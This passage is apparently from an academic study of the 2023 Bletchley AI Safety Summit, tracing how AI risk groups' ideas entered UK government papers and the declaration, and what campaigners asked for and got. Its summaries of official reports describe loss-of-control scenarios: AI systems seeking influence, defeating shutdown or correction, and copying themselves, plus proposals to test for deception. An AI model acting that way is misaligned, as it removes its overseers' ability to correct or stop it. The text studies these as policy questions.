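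They called the need for a clearer, evidence-based picture of the risks "a key theme", and suggested that Britain would be well placed to lead an assessment of the evidence. They published this on 31 October, after Sunak had proposed such an assessment in his speech to the Royal Society. After the summit, ministers told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead it, and called it a "State of the Science" report. The consultation may have helped to produce the idea, but it is at least as likely that officials noticed the comments that supported their plans.

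The events had little chance of changing the summit's scope, but they gave negotiators a record of the subjects it left out, several of which reappeared in the declaration.

### How the October papers treated existential risk

In late October the government published a discussion paper on frontier AI with two supporting reports, described in its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. One report drew partly on intelligence assessments and covered threats to safety and security up to 2025. The other, by the Government Office for Science, looked ahead to 2030.

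The discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, names no authors. It credits a review panel of eight, who commented on it without endorsing it:

- Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the two AI researchers on the taskforce's advisory board
- Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI
- Sara Hooker of Cohere for AI
- William Isaac of Google DeepMind
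- Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face
- Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute
- John McDermid, a specialist in safety engineering at the University of York

Christiano was the only panel member from an AI risk organisation. Because Narayanan was also on the panel, the drafters could expect objections both that they had overstated the risks and that they had understated them, so they hedged their claims.

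Besides misuse and loss of control, they also covered societal harms such as bias and unemployment, which were outside the summit's scope. They described loss of control as two processes that could reinforce each other. In one, people hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, until taking them back becomes impractical. In the other, AI systems act to increase their own influence. To do this, a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to overcome people's efforts to stop it. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals that its developers never intended.

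The drafters judged that existing systems had too little of that ability to pose a significant risk. But they saw early signs of it in manipulation and cyberattacks, and cited ARC Evals' tests as evidence that AI agents could perform some of the tasks involved in copying themselves. They called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The footnotes show more clearly where the argument came from. For the gradual loss of control, the drafters cited *What Failure Looks Like*, an essay Christiano posted on an internet forum for alignment researchers in 2019. For the claim that many different goals would lead a system to seek power, they cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. They quoted the whole extinction statement in a note as evidence that many experts were concerned. They also cited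 several papers not yet published, including one by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and his co-authors, which suggests that they were in touch with people in the field. They twice cited an opposing article, in which the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that talk of the end of humanity distracted from real harm.

This is some of the strongest evidence that the AI risk organisations' ideas reached the government. One argument made its way from a forum post into an official paper for the summit, and the argument's author was one of the paper's reviewers. But the paper was not government policy, and officials wrote only that the risks "require further research".

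The drafters left the word "existential" out of their main text and wrote of "catastrophic" consequences instead. In the introduction, they named the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would "permanently deny us and future generations" its benefits. One meaning of "existential risk" is the permanent loss of a better future, but here that loss would come from people rejecting AI.

The Government Office for Science was more direct. In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), its staff wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems, although many experts thought it highly unlikely. To pose one, they reasoned, a model would have to gain some control over systems such as weapons or finance, and then defeat people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. They outlined three ways this might happen:

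1. A highly capable system that improves itself pursues its goals in a way that harms people.
2. One company gets so far ahead that its model controls many important systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
3. People come to depend irreversibly on systems they don't understand.

They pointed out that many of the people predicting human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it, and said it would be inefficient to focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear present ones. Of their five scenarios for 2030, one ended with a company releasing something like AGI and another with general disappointment in AI.

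The office began this work in April 2023, before the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement. Its report listed 50 individual experts with their employers. Five had posts at AI risk organisations: Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER, Korinek of GovAI, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research. Google DeepMind alone had seven, including Demis Hassabis. Most of the others came from universities, public bodies and other companies. The AI risk organisations had some say in the report, but judging by these numbers, Google DeepMind had more.

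### Who was on the attendance list

In early October Clifford said that the summit would have about 100 participants and that he expected a rough split between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and representatives of civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 31 October, named the participating organisations but not the people: 27 governments besides Britain's, 7 multilateral bodies, 46 organisations under "academia and civil society" and 40 from industry.

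Those headings do not show how many AI risk organisations there were, because officials put Apollo Research and Conjecture under industry and the rest under civil society. The table below regroups the 86 non-governmental entries, counting each once. The AI risk group contains organisations whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI, plus Open Philanthropy, the main funder of such work. All other entries are grouped by type of body.

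| Type | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, their research arms and trade bodies | 37 | OpenAI, Tencent, Palantir, techUK |
| Universities and their institutes | 18 | Stanford, National University of Singapore, Mila |
| Other civil society, think tanks and non-profits | 13 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, RAND |
| AI risk organisations | 9 | ARC, CAIS, CLTR, GovAI, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Apollo Research, Conjecture, Concordia AI |
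| Academies, public bodies and research institutes outside universities | 9 | Royal Society, Chinese Academy of Sciences, ARIA |

A stricter count would leave six, excluding Conjecture because it is a company, Open Philanthropy because it also funds many other causes, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, because it works on AI safety more generally. On either count, AI risk organisations were a small part of the whole list. Their critics had most reason to notice their much larger share of the non-profits and campaign groups, with nine entries against thirteen for all other groups of that kind.

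Companies were by far the largest group of attendees. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry entries had their headquarters in the United States.

The counts are only a rough guide to who attended. Oxford University appears three times, once under its own name and twice through its institutes. A university entry could also represent a well-known advocate without naming them. Berkeley was Stuart Russell's university, and Bengio worked at both Mila and the Université de Montréal, which have an entry each. An organisation could also attend without affecting anything, particularly as governments released the declaration on the first day, so any contribution from non-governmental guests to its text must have come before the summit.

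### From "extinction" to "serious, even catastrophic, harm"

Press reports in October described a draft summit statement that warned of "catastrophic harm". The UK government published the final version as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The warning changed across four texts from that year as more people had to agree to it.

| Date in 2023 | Text | Gravest harm mentioned | What should happen |
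|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May | CAIS statement | "extinction" | Reducing the risk should be "a global priority" |
| 25 October | Government Office for Science report | An "existential threat" that the evidence can't rule out | No policy proposed |
| October | Draft summit statement, as reported | "catastrophic harm" | Governments should warn of the danger together |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Governments will "identify, understand and as appropriate act" |

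The negotiators kept the word "catastrophic", which was a success for the people who had spent years trying to get governments to use it. They also kept other ideas from the AI risk organisations. The governments accepted that frontier AI posed particular risks, that harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional", and that part of the problem lay in control and "alignment with human intent". They agreed that nobody fully understood what the models could do. They placed "a particularly strong responsibility" on developers to make their systems safe, including by testing them.

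The governments did not repeat CAIS's word "extinction" or its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS had asked for action against the risk to be a global priority, whereas the governments described understanding the risk and the possible remedies as "especially urgent". The phrase "as appropriate act" left each government to decide what action was appropriate.

The declaration is also much broader than the scope published in September. The governments said that human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection needed attention, and called these issues "critically important". They mentioned the digital divide and support for developing countries. They also included disinformation, which the British had left to other forums, in the paragraph on frontier risks, alongside cybersecurity and biotechnology.

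Other governments probably asked for much of this, though the negotiating record is not public. Some of the wording closely matches a text that G20 leaders had agreed in New Delhi that September. Their list of concerns, which ran from human rights and transparency to privacy and data protection, is almost identical to the list in the Bletchley Declaration. The two texts also give almost identical advice to take a "pro-innovation" approach that weighs the benefits of AI against its risks. Britain belongs to the G20 and had approved both passages. Black had negotiated at the G20 and would have known that governments agree most quickly to words they have already accepted. Britain may therefore have included the material on bias and privacy to secure agreement on catastrophic harm, using wording that required little concession from anyone.

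Summit sessions on 1 November covered misuse, unpredictable advances in AI, loss of control and the effects of frontier AI on society. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), one group concluded that developers could not withdraw an open model with dangerous abilities once they had released it. AI risk organisations often made this argument, but the group also wanted an open discussion of the benefits.

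The declaration names the European Union and 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China. That makes 29 parties, though ministers usually spoke of 28 governments. It describes them as "represented" and has no signatures. Chile is named, although it was not on the attendance list published the day before. New Zealand was on that list but did not join the declaration until 23 October 2024.

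### A threat accepted without emergency powers

In the terms of securitization theory, the signatories of the extinction statement declared the threat in May, and Sunak repeated their warning with a prime minister's authority when he read it out in his October speech. He was careful to reassure people too. The engineering institution IET quoted him as promising to address their fears "head on" and give them "peace of mind". He also said that extinction was nothing to lose sleep over at present, a reassurance that people seeking emergency powers don't usually give.

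The other governments, the most important audience, agreed that AI could cause catastrophe but not that it threatened human survival. The think tank CSIS judged in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the summit had moved long-term risks to the forefront of the AI safety discussion. That seems right, and it is a change in what governments were willing to discuss, but it fell short of Sunak's ambition that summer to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation. LBC noted in *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* that by the time the delegates arrived, war in the Middle East had taken up world leaders' attention and President Biden had signed his own order on AI.

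The governments agreed to support a network of scientific research and to meet again in 2024, Bengio began his report, and Britain set up AISI. Governments ordinarily do such things about a subject they find important and don't yet understand, and none of these steps stopped a company from training a model.

Barry Buzan and his co-authors set a lower bar. They require only that the threat gain enough acceptance for a government to be able to justify an emergency measure, whether or not it adopts one. The result is harder to judge by that standard. A government that wanted to halt a dangerous training run after November 2023 could have cited a text in which the United States, China and 26 other countries recognised the potential for catastrophic harm, but it would also have had to explain why the same text recommends a "proportionate" and "pro-innovation" approach.

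The clearest departures from normal procedure were inside the British government, in the authority delegated to the taskforce and its contracts awarded without competition. Ministers and officials justified both more by urgency and the shortage of experts than by any threat of extinction. Both practices began months before the summit.

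## What campaigners asked of the summit and what they got

Between July and October 2023, several AI risk organisations published what they wanted from the Bletchley summit. Comparing their requests with the results gives a rough test of their influence. A group that asked for a law and got none clearly lacked the power to get one, but success is harder to interpret because officials may already have been planning what a group requested, such as more summits.

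### A ban above a certain size

*Taking control* (Miotti 2023), a paper for the governments going to Bletchley, contained the most demanding proposals. Andrea Miotti worked for Conjecture, Connor Leahy's company, and for Control AI, a campaign group that started that October. Miotti and Akash Wasil, also of Control AI, were equal authors of the original version. They quoted Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" at length and ended by endorsing his wish to slow the race.

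Miotti and Wasil wanted a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would run the world's only project to develop AGI. Its scientists would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, studying how to control advanced systems, much as on the Island in Hogarth's essay. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", meaning the staff and procedures to detect a dangerous system, raise the alarm and quickly halt its training or use.

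Under the MAGIC proposal, nobody outside MAGIC could train a model with more than 10^24 floating point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The proposal described this as around the size of ChatGPT. The limit was low even by the standards of people who worried about frontier AI. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, a brief for the next summit by the European think tank CFG, set its threshold for models of unknown ability and safety ten times higher.

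The paper also proposed a lower "danger threshold". Between the two limits, a company could train a model only after giving regulators positive evidence that it would be safe, as the builders of nuclear reactors must. It might have to show that the model could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting round its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. The paper acknowledged that AI experts didn't know how to provide such evidence, so in practice the rule would have stopped work between the thresholds until somebody learned how.

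The campaigners imagined one major country acting first by adopting a national cap and holding regular emergency drills. In one drill, the government would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Countries would see a draft treaty at a second summit six months after Bletchley, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year.

The paper claims strong public support in Britain and America. It cites an American poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 82 per cent preferred to slow AI development, and a British poll that Control AI itself commissioned, in which 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog". The poll questions were far more general than the proposals, and none of the reported results was about a limit on computing power.

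Miotti and Wasil also attacked responsible scaling policies (RSPs), under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities as they grow and decides how to manage the risks it finds. Anthropic and ARC Evals had proposed such policies, and the summit's discussion topics included "responsible capabilities scaling". Miotti and Wasil objected that an RSP treats a model as safe until a tester shows otherwise, that tests could find only the dangers somebody had thought to look for, and that a company could abandon its policy if it decided a rival was more dangerous. ARC Evals was a partner of the taskforce, so AI risk organisations were giving the government opposite advice on how to deal with the companies.

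### The summit by Control AI's own scale

*Taking control* includes a scale for judging the summit, with three grades. The table applies each criterion to the outcome.

| Grade | Criterion | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | Governments endorse voluntary measures that do not address extinction | Yes |
| Insufficient | They fail to agree on common principles | No, they agreed the declaration |
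| Insufficient | Companies govern themselves, with no enforcement and no duty to prove safety | Mostly, though governments would test some models |
| Insufficient | Companies can keep building larger models indefinitely | Yes |
| Adequate | Everyone acknowledges that frontier AI poses an extinction risk | No, only a potential for catastrophic harm |
| Adequate | Governments agree in principle to limit further scaling | No |
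| Adequate | They agree that developers must prove very advanced AI safe first | No, though they gave developers a strong responsibility for safety |
| Adequate | They make an international regime for frontier AI a priority | Partly, through more summits and a shared scientific report |
| Excellent | The summit publicly acknowledges the risks from advanced AI | Yes |
| Excellent | Leaders agree that there should be concrete limits on scaling | No |
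| Excellent | They commit to ending the race to AGI | No |
| Excellent | They recognise the urgency of an international regulator | No |

The summit rates as "insufficient". The scale is a little odd, because the first condition for "excellent" is easier to meet than the first condition for "adequate". It also has no grade for a summit where governments agree on principles but decline to limit anything, which is roughly what happened. But no reasonable adjustment to the scale would raise the summit to "adequate", which required governments to accept the need for limits.

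Leahy was much happier with the summit than his colleague's scale would suggest. In *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, he told Perrigo (2023) that Britain had done "something really phenomenal", and described the summit as a place to lay the groundwork for policy rather than make it. In *On the UK Summit* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the results with various people's earlier goals. He complained that the declaration neglected existential risk, but counted the further summits and the companies' published safety policies among the gains.

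On its web page *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* (2023), Control AI claims that it reversed an endorsement of scaling policies, kept them out of the communiqué, and left Sunak refusing to use the term when asked about it. This could be true, since the declaration doesn't endorse such policies by name. But Control AI gives no earlier draft that did, and diplomats had other reasons to avoid a term that had only just come into use. The companies still published safety policies at the government's request.

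The group also lists among its achievements a speech in which Sunak recognised AI as a "major extinction risk". This claim is harder to accept, because Sunak had been repeating the extinction warning since June, four months before Control AI existed, and in the speech he treated extinction as a remote possibility.

### Sunak at the Royal Society

Sunak gave the speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. He listed the dangers roughly in order of how strange they would sound to the public. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, terrorists could use it to spread fear, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Finally, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", people could completely lose control of a superintelligent system. He then read out the extinction statement.

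He immediately qualified it by saying that some experts thought this would never happen. But he reasoned that the consequences would be very serious, and that leaders had to take the warning seriously when many of the biggest developers of the technology were giving it themselves. He was appealing to the authority of the companies, and he named no AI risk organisation, even though one had written the sentence he quoted.

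Sunak then said that only the developers were testing AI for safety. He exaggerated, since ARC Evals already did some of this work. He argued that the country should not rely on developers "marking their own homework", and that governments had to do the testing because only they could properly assess risks to national security. He announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do this testing and promised to make its work available to the world.

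He still declined to "rush to regulate". He said that it was hard to write laws for something so poorly understood, and that he favoured a presumption towards innovation as a "point of principle".

Control AI agreed with Sunak that AI was poorly understood but drew the opposite conclusion. Miotti and Wasil argued that if nobody can show that a system is safe, nobody should be allowed to build it, while Sunak thought the state should learn more before it restricted anyone. They disagreed about who should bear the consequences of not knowing, and that disagreement does not depend on how likely extinction is. Six weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) had offered a middle position. It advised governments not to let the apparent complexity of AI stop them from acting, because many useful measures would work however the technology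 turned out.

One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said Sunak objected to companies marking their own homework but seemed content to let them carry on. This is a little unfair, because the AI Safety Institute would also test their models, though it would have no power to block a release.

The last part of the speech was about growth. Sunak promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer (nearly ten times the cost of the taskforce), £2.5 billion for quantum computers and another £100 million to speed up the use of AI in finding treatments for incurable diseases.

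### The Future of Life Institute's letter

FLI made its recommendations in a letter to Sunak and Michelle Donelan dated 10 September. The letter included a draft declaration that referred to "potentially catastrophic consequences" but not to extinction, so FLI was asking for roughly the wording that governments later accepted. FLI also wanted the declaration to say that advanced AI should be "carefully regulated", like other potentially dangerous technologies, but it got much less of what it asked for on regulation.

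FLI did best on its requests about meetings and information. It wanted another summit in six months, suggesting May 2024, and one every six months after that. The governments agreed to meet in South Korea in about six months and later in France. FLI also wanted Britain to invite China and to encourage companies to share information with the taskforce. Sunak invited China and defended the decision in his speech. Three companies had already promised in June to give access to their models.

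One piece of FLI's advice seems more likely to have influenced the government. FLI told the British to ask companies for their safety plans before the summit and to show these to other governments. The government did question the companies about their safety policies, and Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit* that seven published their answers. FLI's request was specific and came before the result, but the official objectives of 4 September had already covered safety measures for individual organisations, and other groups were asking for something similar.

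FLI's requests for binding measures failed. It had wanted each country to adopt a safety strategy with compulsory independent audits, restrictions on open models with dangerous abilities, and changes to liability law. It also wanted companies to eventually need licences for large training runs, and a working group to design a global agency in time for the next summit. FLI asked Sunak to bring forward British legislation as well, because it thought neither existing regulators nor voluntary guidelines could manage risks on this scale.

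FLI's letter covered a broader range of harms than the group's reputation might suggest. In it, FLI recommended a session on harm that algorithms had already done, with speakers on Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The government chose frontier AI as the summit's scope, which left little room for either.

### Two groups closer to the government

CLTR wanted to move from general promises to rules governments could enforce. Before the summit, it called for detailed company commitments that outsiders could verify, in *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*. It wanted governments to promise legal reporting requirements for AI companies and to commit to regulation by a set date, such as the end of 2024. It also wanted independent experts at the centre of the preparations to balance the companies' influence.

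CLTR had unusually good access. In August its staff co-wrote a briefing paper for the government with researchers from the Alan Turing Institute (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). CLTR also ran workshops with the government's Office for AI, discussed reporting rules with policymakers, and contributed to an official report on safety practices for frontier AI companies. Afterwards its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, began spending a day a week at DSIT to advise on regulation, according to CLTR's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*.

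Through this access, CLTR helped to write the official report's section on model reporting, but it did not get the legal duty to report that it had campaigned for. The section describes reporting as one of nine practices that companies could choose to adopt. The companies did not fully adopt the voluntary version either. The University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* reports that a Cambridge researcher quickly checked six of them against the government's 42-point outline and found that none met all of it.

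GovAI's proposals were the most modest, and most of them came true. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, summarised a private workshop held without government involvement. They did not present the ideas as GovAI's official position. According to Mowshowitz, the proposal dates from 10 July, eight weeks before the government published its objectives. It sorted the possible outcomes into six groups:

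- a joint statement by governments, at least acknowledging extreme risks as a global priority
- the beginnings of new international institutions
- publicity for British policies, including model evaluation and a possible licensing regime
- commitments from the AI laboratories
- better public and official understanding of the risks
- annual summits

By November the governments had a statement, more summits were planned, and the United States had announced a safety institute like Britain's. One of the workshop's suggestions was that laboratories promise to pause if a test went badly. The laboratories had published policies but had not made that promise as a group. There was no licensing regime. The only progress towards new international institutions was an expert panel, and in their later article Garfinkel and colleagues still suggested a working group to study whether such institutions were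 needed. They nonetheless called the summit "largely a success".

The workshop's list resembles the official objectives from September quite closely. Officials may have read it, as they knew several people at GovAI. But almost any government planning a summit would want a joint statement, some promises from industry and another meeting, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the list influenced the objectives.

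### Demands and results

The table starts with the requests that the summit or the British government largely met.

| Demand | Who proposed it | Result by November 2023 | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint statement on extreme risks | FLI, GovAI authors | Agreed, without "extinction" | The British government |
| Further summits | FLI, GovAI authors | Agreed | The British government, in its September objectives |
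| An invitation to China | FLI, most of those who raised it at GovAI's workshop | Invited, and joined the declaration | Sunak |
| Published company safety policies | FLI; CLTR wanted detailed, verifiable commitments | Seven companies published; following them was voluntary | The British government |
| Government testing of new models | FLI, GovAI authors | Agreed voluntarily, building on promises made in June | Sunak and the companies; the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted testing before release |
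| More public money for safety research | FLI | Support for research in the declaration; Britain's £100 million dated from April | The British government |
| Legal reporting duties | CLTR, FLI | None in Britain; an executive order in the United States | President Biden's administration |
| A British law, or a date for one | FLI, CLTR | Not granted | AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others wanted regulation |
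| Licences for the most advanced AI | FLI, GovAI workshop | Not granted | Some staff of AI companies |
| A global AI agency | FLI, Control AI | Not granted | Some researchers, including Microsoft staff |
| Proof of safety before development | Control AI | Not granted | Hogarth, in his April essay |
| A cap on training compute | Control AI | Not granted | Pause AI, which wanted a temporary halt above GPT-4 |

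The groups that asked for testing, research and state expertise got more than those that asked for limits. The British government met all six requests in the top half at least in part and granted none of the six in the bottom half. But ministers had decided on much of the top half before the campaigners wrote their proposals. The campaigners most plausibly influenced narrower decisions, such as the publication of company policies and perhaps the short gap before the next summit.

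Control AI's plan resembled Hogarth's own essay, and he was chairing the taskforce when the paper came out, yet the stricter proposals failed. This suggests that having a sympathetic person in office was not enough to bring about limits on development.

The campaigners lost even though others also wanted rules. In AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, CLTR appears beside the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which were mainly concerned with the harm AI was already doing. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing before release and greater accountability would help with many risks. Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted by the University of Oxford (2023), thought the summaries of the summit's first-day discussions strongly supported regulation in Britain. The UK government published those summaries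 as chair of the summit, but stated that they were not British policy.

### Why the limits failed

One explanation is that governments agreed with the campaigners that there was a problem but did not adopt their remedy. The declaration supports this, as does a researcher's remark in a University of Oxford (2024) article on the eve of the next summit, that the world had agreed on the need for action and now had to move from "vague proposals to concrete commitments". The campaigners had got their subject onto the agenda, with a good deal of help from the companies, but governments had not accepted that it mattered most. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and found a polite but basic disagreement. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he wrote that world leaders would one day have to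 decide whether to put existential risk at the centre of policy, and that Bletchley "was not yet that moment".

A more cynical explanation is that the government adopted only those of the campaigners' ideas that the companies could accept. Everything the companies agreed to at Bletchley was voluntary. That summer, officials had asked them to hand over their models' weights, and dropped the request when they refused. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI told reporters at the summit that he disagreed with a pause on training, though he thought the industry might have to consider one within about five years.

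This explains the fate of the compute cap very well, but it is less convincing on licensing and reporting. Company staff had helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed registration and licences. Two Microsoft employees had co-written *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed international certification. None of them was speaking for an employer, and a large company can have selfish reasons to want rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Still, the British government stopped short of measures that company employees had helped to propose. That same week, President Biden ordered companies to tell the American government when they were training potentially dangerous models and to share their safety results.

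The government's economic policy therefore explains the British refusals better than a company veto does. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told guests at Google DeepMind's headquarters that for her the biggest risk was "missing out" on what AI could offer. She worried that frightening people too much would slow its adoption in the health service and on the transport network. In March, before there was a summit to lobby, her department had already called specific regulation of foundation models "premature".

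## The critics: exclusion, distraction and capture

Critics of the Bletchley summit made three complaints, often together: that the government had shut out the people AI already affected, that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harm, and that private interests had captured British policy. Each complaint needs its own evidence and would have its own remedy. Ministers could have invited ten trade unions and still spent both days on loss of control over AI, or discussed biased algorithms only with company executives.

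### The open letter of 30 October

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the event was "a missed opportunity". The letter's organisers were the TUC, the federation of British trade unions; Connected by Data, a campaign to give communities a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which works on privacy and free expression online.

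The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the government had involved civil society only selectively. They argued that AI was already harming millions of people, as employers used algorithms to fire workers and lenders unfairly profiled applicants by identity or postcode. They also objected to biometric surveillance, to discredited methods of predictive policing, and to a handful of technology companies squeezing out artists and small businesses. They thought that tackling these problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

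Amnesty International, Liberty and the main American and European union federations signed. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists, along with two recent government advisers. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, and Neil Lawrence had been interim chair of the data ethics board that ministers disbanded that September.

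Kate Bell of the TUC complained that the future of AI was in the hands of "tech bros and politicians". Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Her criticism was more awkward for ministers, who could have acted on it without a summit or the agreement of China or any other country.

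Participation in the summit can fairly be called selective. The complaint holds up well for workers, because the UK government's list of participating organisations includes techUK, the technology companies' trade body, but no trade union. It holds up less well for civil society as a whole, because the list also includes the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

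Attending the summit did not guarantee influence. Vidushi Marda, who is based in Bangalore and attended for the non-profit REAL ML, asked Perrigo why most of the civil society delegates came from Britain and America. She said that the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Being on the list does not show that the AI risk organisations had influence either. Protesters from the campaign group Pause AI, who also feared catastrophe, stood outside the gate with placards.

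The letter relies on two separate reasons for including people. The first is that people who live with a system know how it fails. This is persuasive when the system is software that manages warehouse staff, but much less so when the question is whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The second is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, regardless of what they know. This reason applies to the risk of extinction as well as to being fired by an algorithm, and the government never really answered it.

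### The government's answer and the AI Fringe

There seems to have been no direct reply to the letter. According to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, had already written on X that the size of the venue limited the summit to about 100 people. This limit does not explain how the guests were chosen.

The government came closest to officially answering its critics on 31 October, when it updated its summary of the consultation before the summit. Officials acknowledged that places were limited, and described their 24 other events as part of a "truly inclusive public dialogue". Their partners included the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution, but they named no union as a partner. They held separate discussions with chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. They also promised that the new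 AI Safety Institute would look at social harms such as bias and disinformation as well as cyber and biological risks.

Ministers could have made a better argument, that Bletchley was mainly a meeting of governments and elected governments already represent workers. But several of the governments there were not elected, and the same argument would have justified leaving out the 40 industry entries on the list.

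People who did not get into Bletchley could go to the AI Fringe, five days of talks from 30 October to 3 November, mostly at the British Library in London. AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) describes it as completely independent of the summit and open to groups that such discussions had usually left out. MCTD's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) reports that the fourth day's sessions covered work, law and bias, cultures of AI safety, and democracy. Chloe Smith, who had attended the Downing Street meeting in May as Technology Secretary, was one of the speakers.

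The Fringe included insiders as well as critics. Its report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, had an editorial team from five organisations, including Connected by Data, which had helped to organise the protest letter, and Faculty, which had a taskforce contract worth nearly half a million pounds. On 31 October the letter's three organisers spoke at another event, the *AI and Society Forum* at the Wellcome Collection. Its hosts allocated free tickets by type of organisation so that people under-represented at both the summit and the Fringe could attend.

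These events gave the summit's critics a platform, but not the one they had asked for. Governments released the Bletchley Declaration on the third day of the Fringe, before the sessions on work and democracy.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, attended the summit and also helped to edit the Fringe report. It favoured a legal duty to test models before release. Such a duty could have protected job applicants and reassured biosecurity officials, so the institute did not need to choose between addressing present and future harms. It did not get a law, and neither did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose staff had much closer contact with officials.

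### What the distraction argument claims

Critics also argued that talk of existential risk distracts governments from present harm, an objection that would apply even if everyone had been invited. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. The argument depends on three premises: that attention and money are limited, that talk of extinction takes up a significant share of them, and that officials would otherwise have spent that share on present harm. Critics usually defend the first two premises but assume the third.

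Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the argument properly before answering it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation
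- it lets companies steer the public discussion towards the future
- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems

For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harm. They thought ChatGPT explained the rise in investment better than talk of existential risk did. On legislation, they pointed out that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They accepted that some distraction was possible, since a person worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, which a person worried about extinction might consider useless.

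This is a decent answer for the United States but less helpful for Britain, where Sunak's government was not legislating on either kind of risk. On Bletchley, Swoboda and colleagues say only that an international summit can be expected to focus on a global danger, as climate summits focus on warming rather than air pollution. But a climate summit's subject is already settled, whereas British officials had to choose which AI risks their summit would cover, and the critics objected to that choice.

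AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated decisions, made a version of the distraction argument that does not depend on anybody forgetting about present harm. Marsh's *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* appeared the week after the summit. Michelle Donelan had defended the summit's scope on a podcast by saying that there had been no in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". Marsh replied that plenty of well-funded organisations already did such work, that they often had links to leading technologists, and that journalists liked writing about catastrophe. He thought that a government ought to be a "counterweight to interests already represented by wealth and power", and that Britain had instead backed those interests.

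Donelan and Marsh may both have been right, because she seems to have meant discussions between governments and he meant non-profits and companies. His figures are less convincing. He contrasted the €113 million technology companies had spent lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million a year one European fund spent on advocacy for rights and democracy. Companies clearly outspend campaigners in Brussels, but the comparison doesn't cover London or the budgets of AI risk organisations.

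Marsh argued that the government could instead have had testers examine how a company treats its workers, where it gets its data and how its computers affect the environment. He cited Kenyan workers who were paid $2 an hour or less to label toxic material for ChatGPT. He also suggested that the new institute could use citizens' assemblies to involve the public in how companies develop AI. The government could have done all this without cancelling the work on biological weapons, though it would have needed some of the same staff and money.

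### Experiments with newspaper headlines

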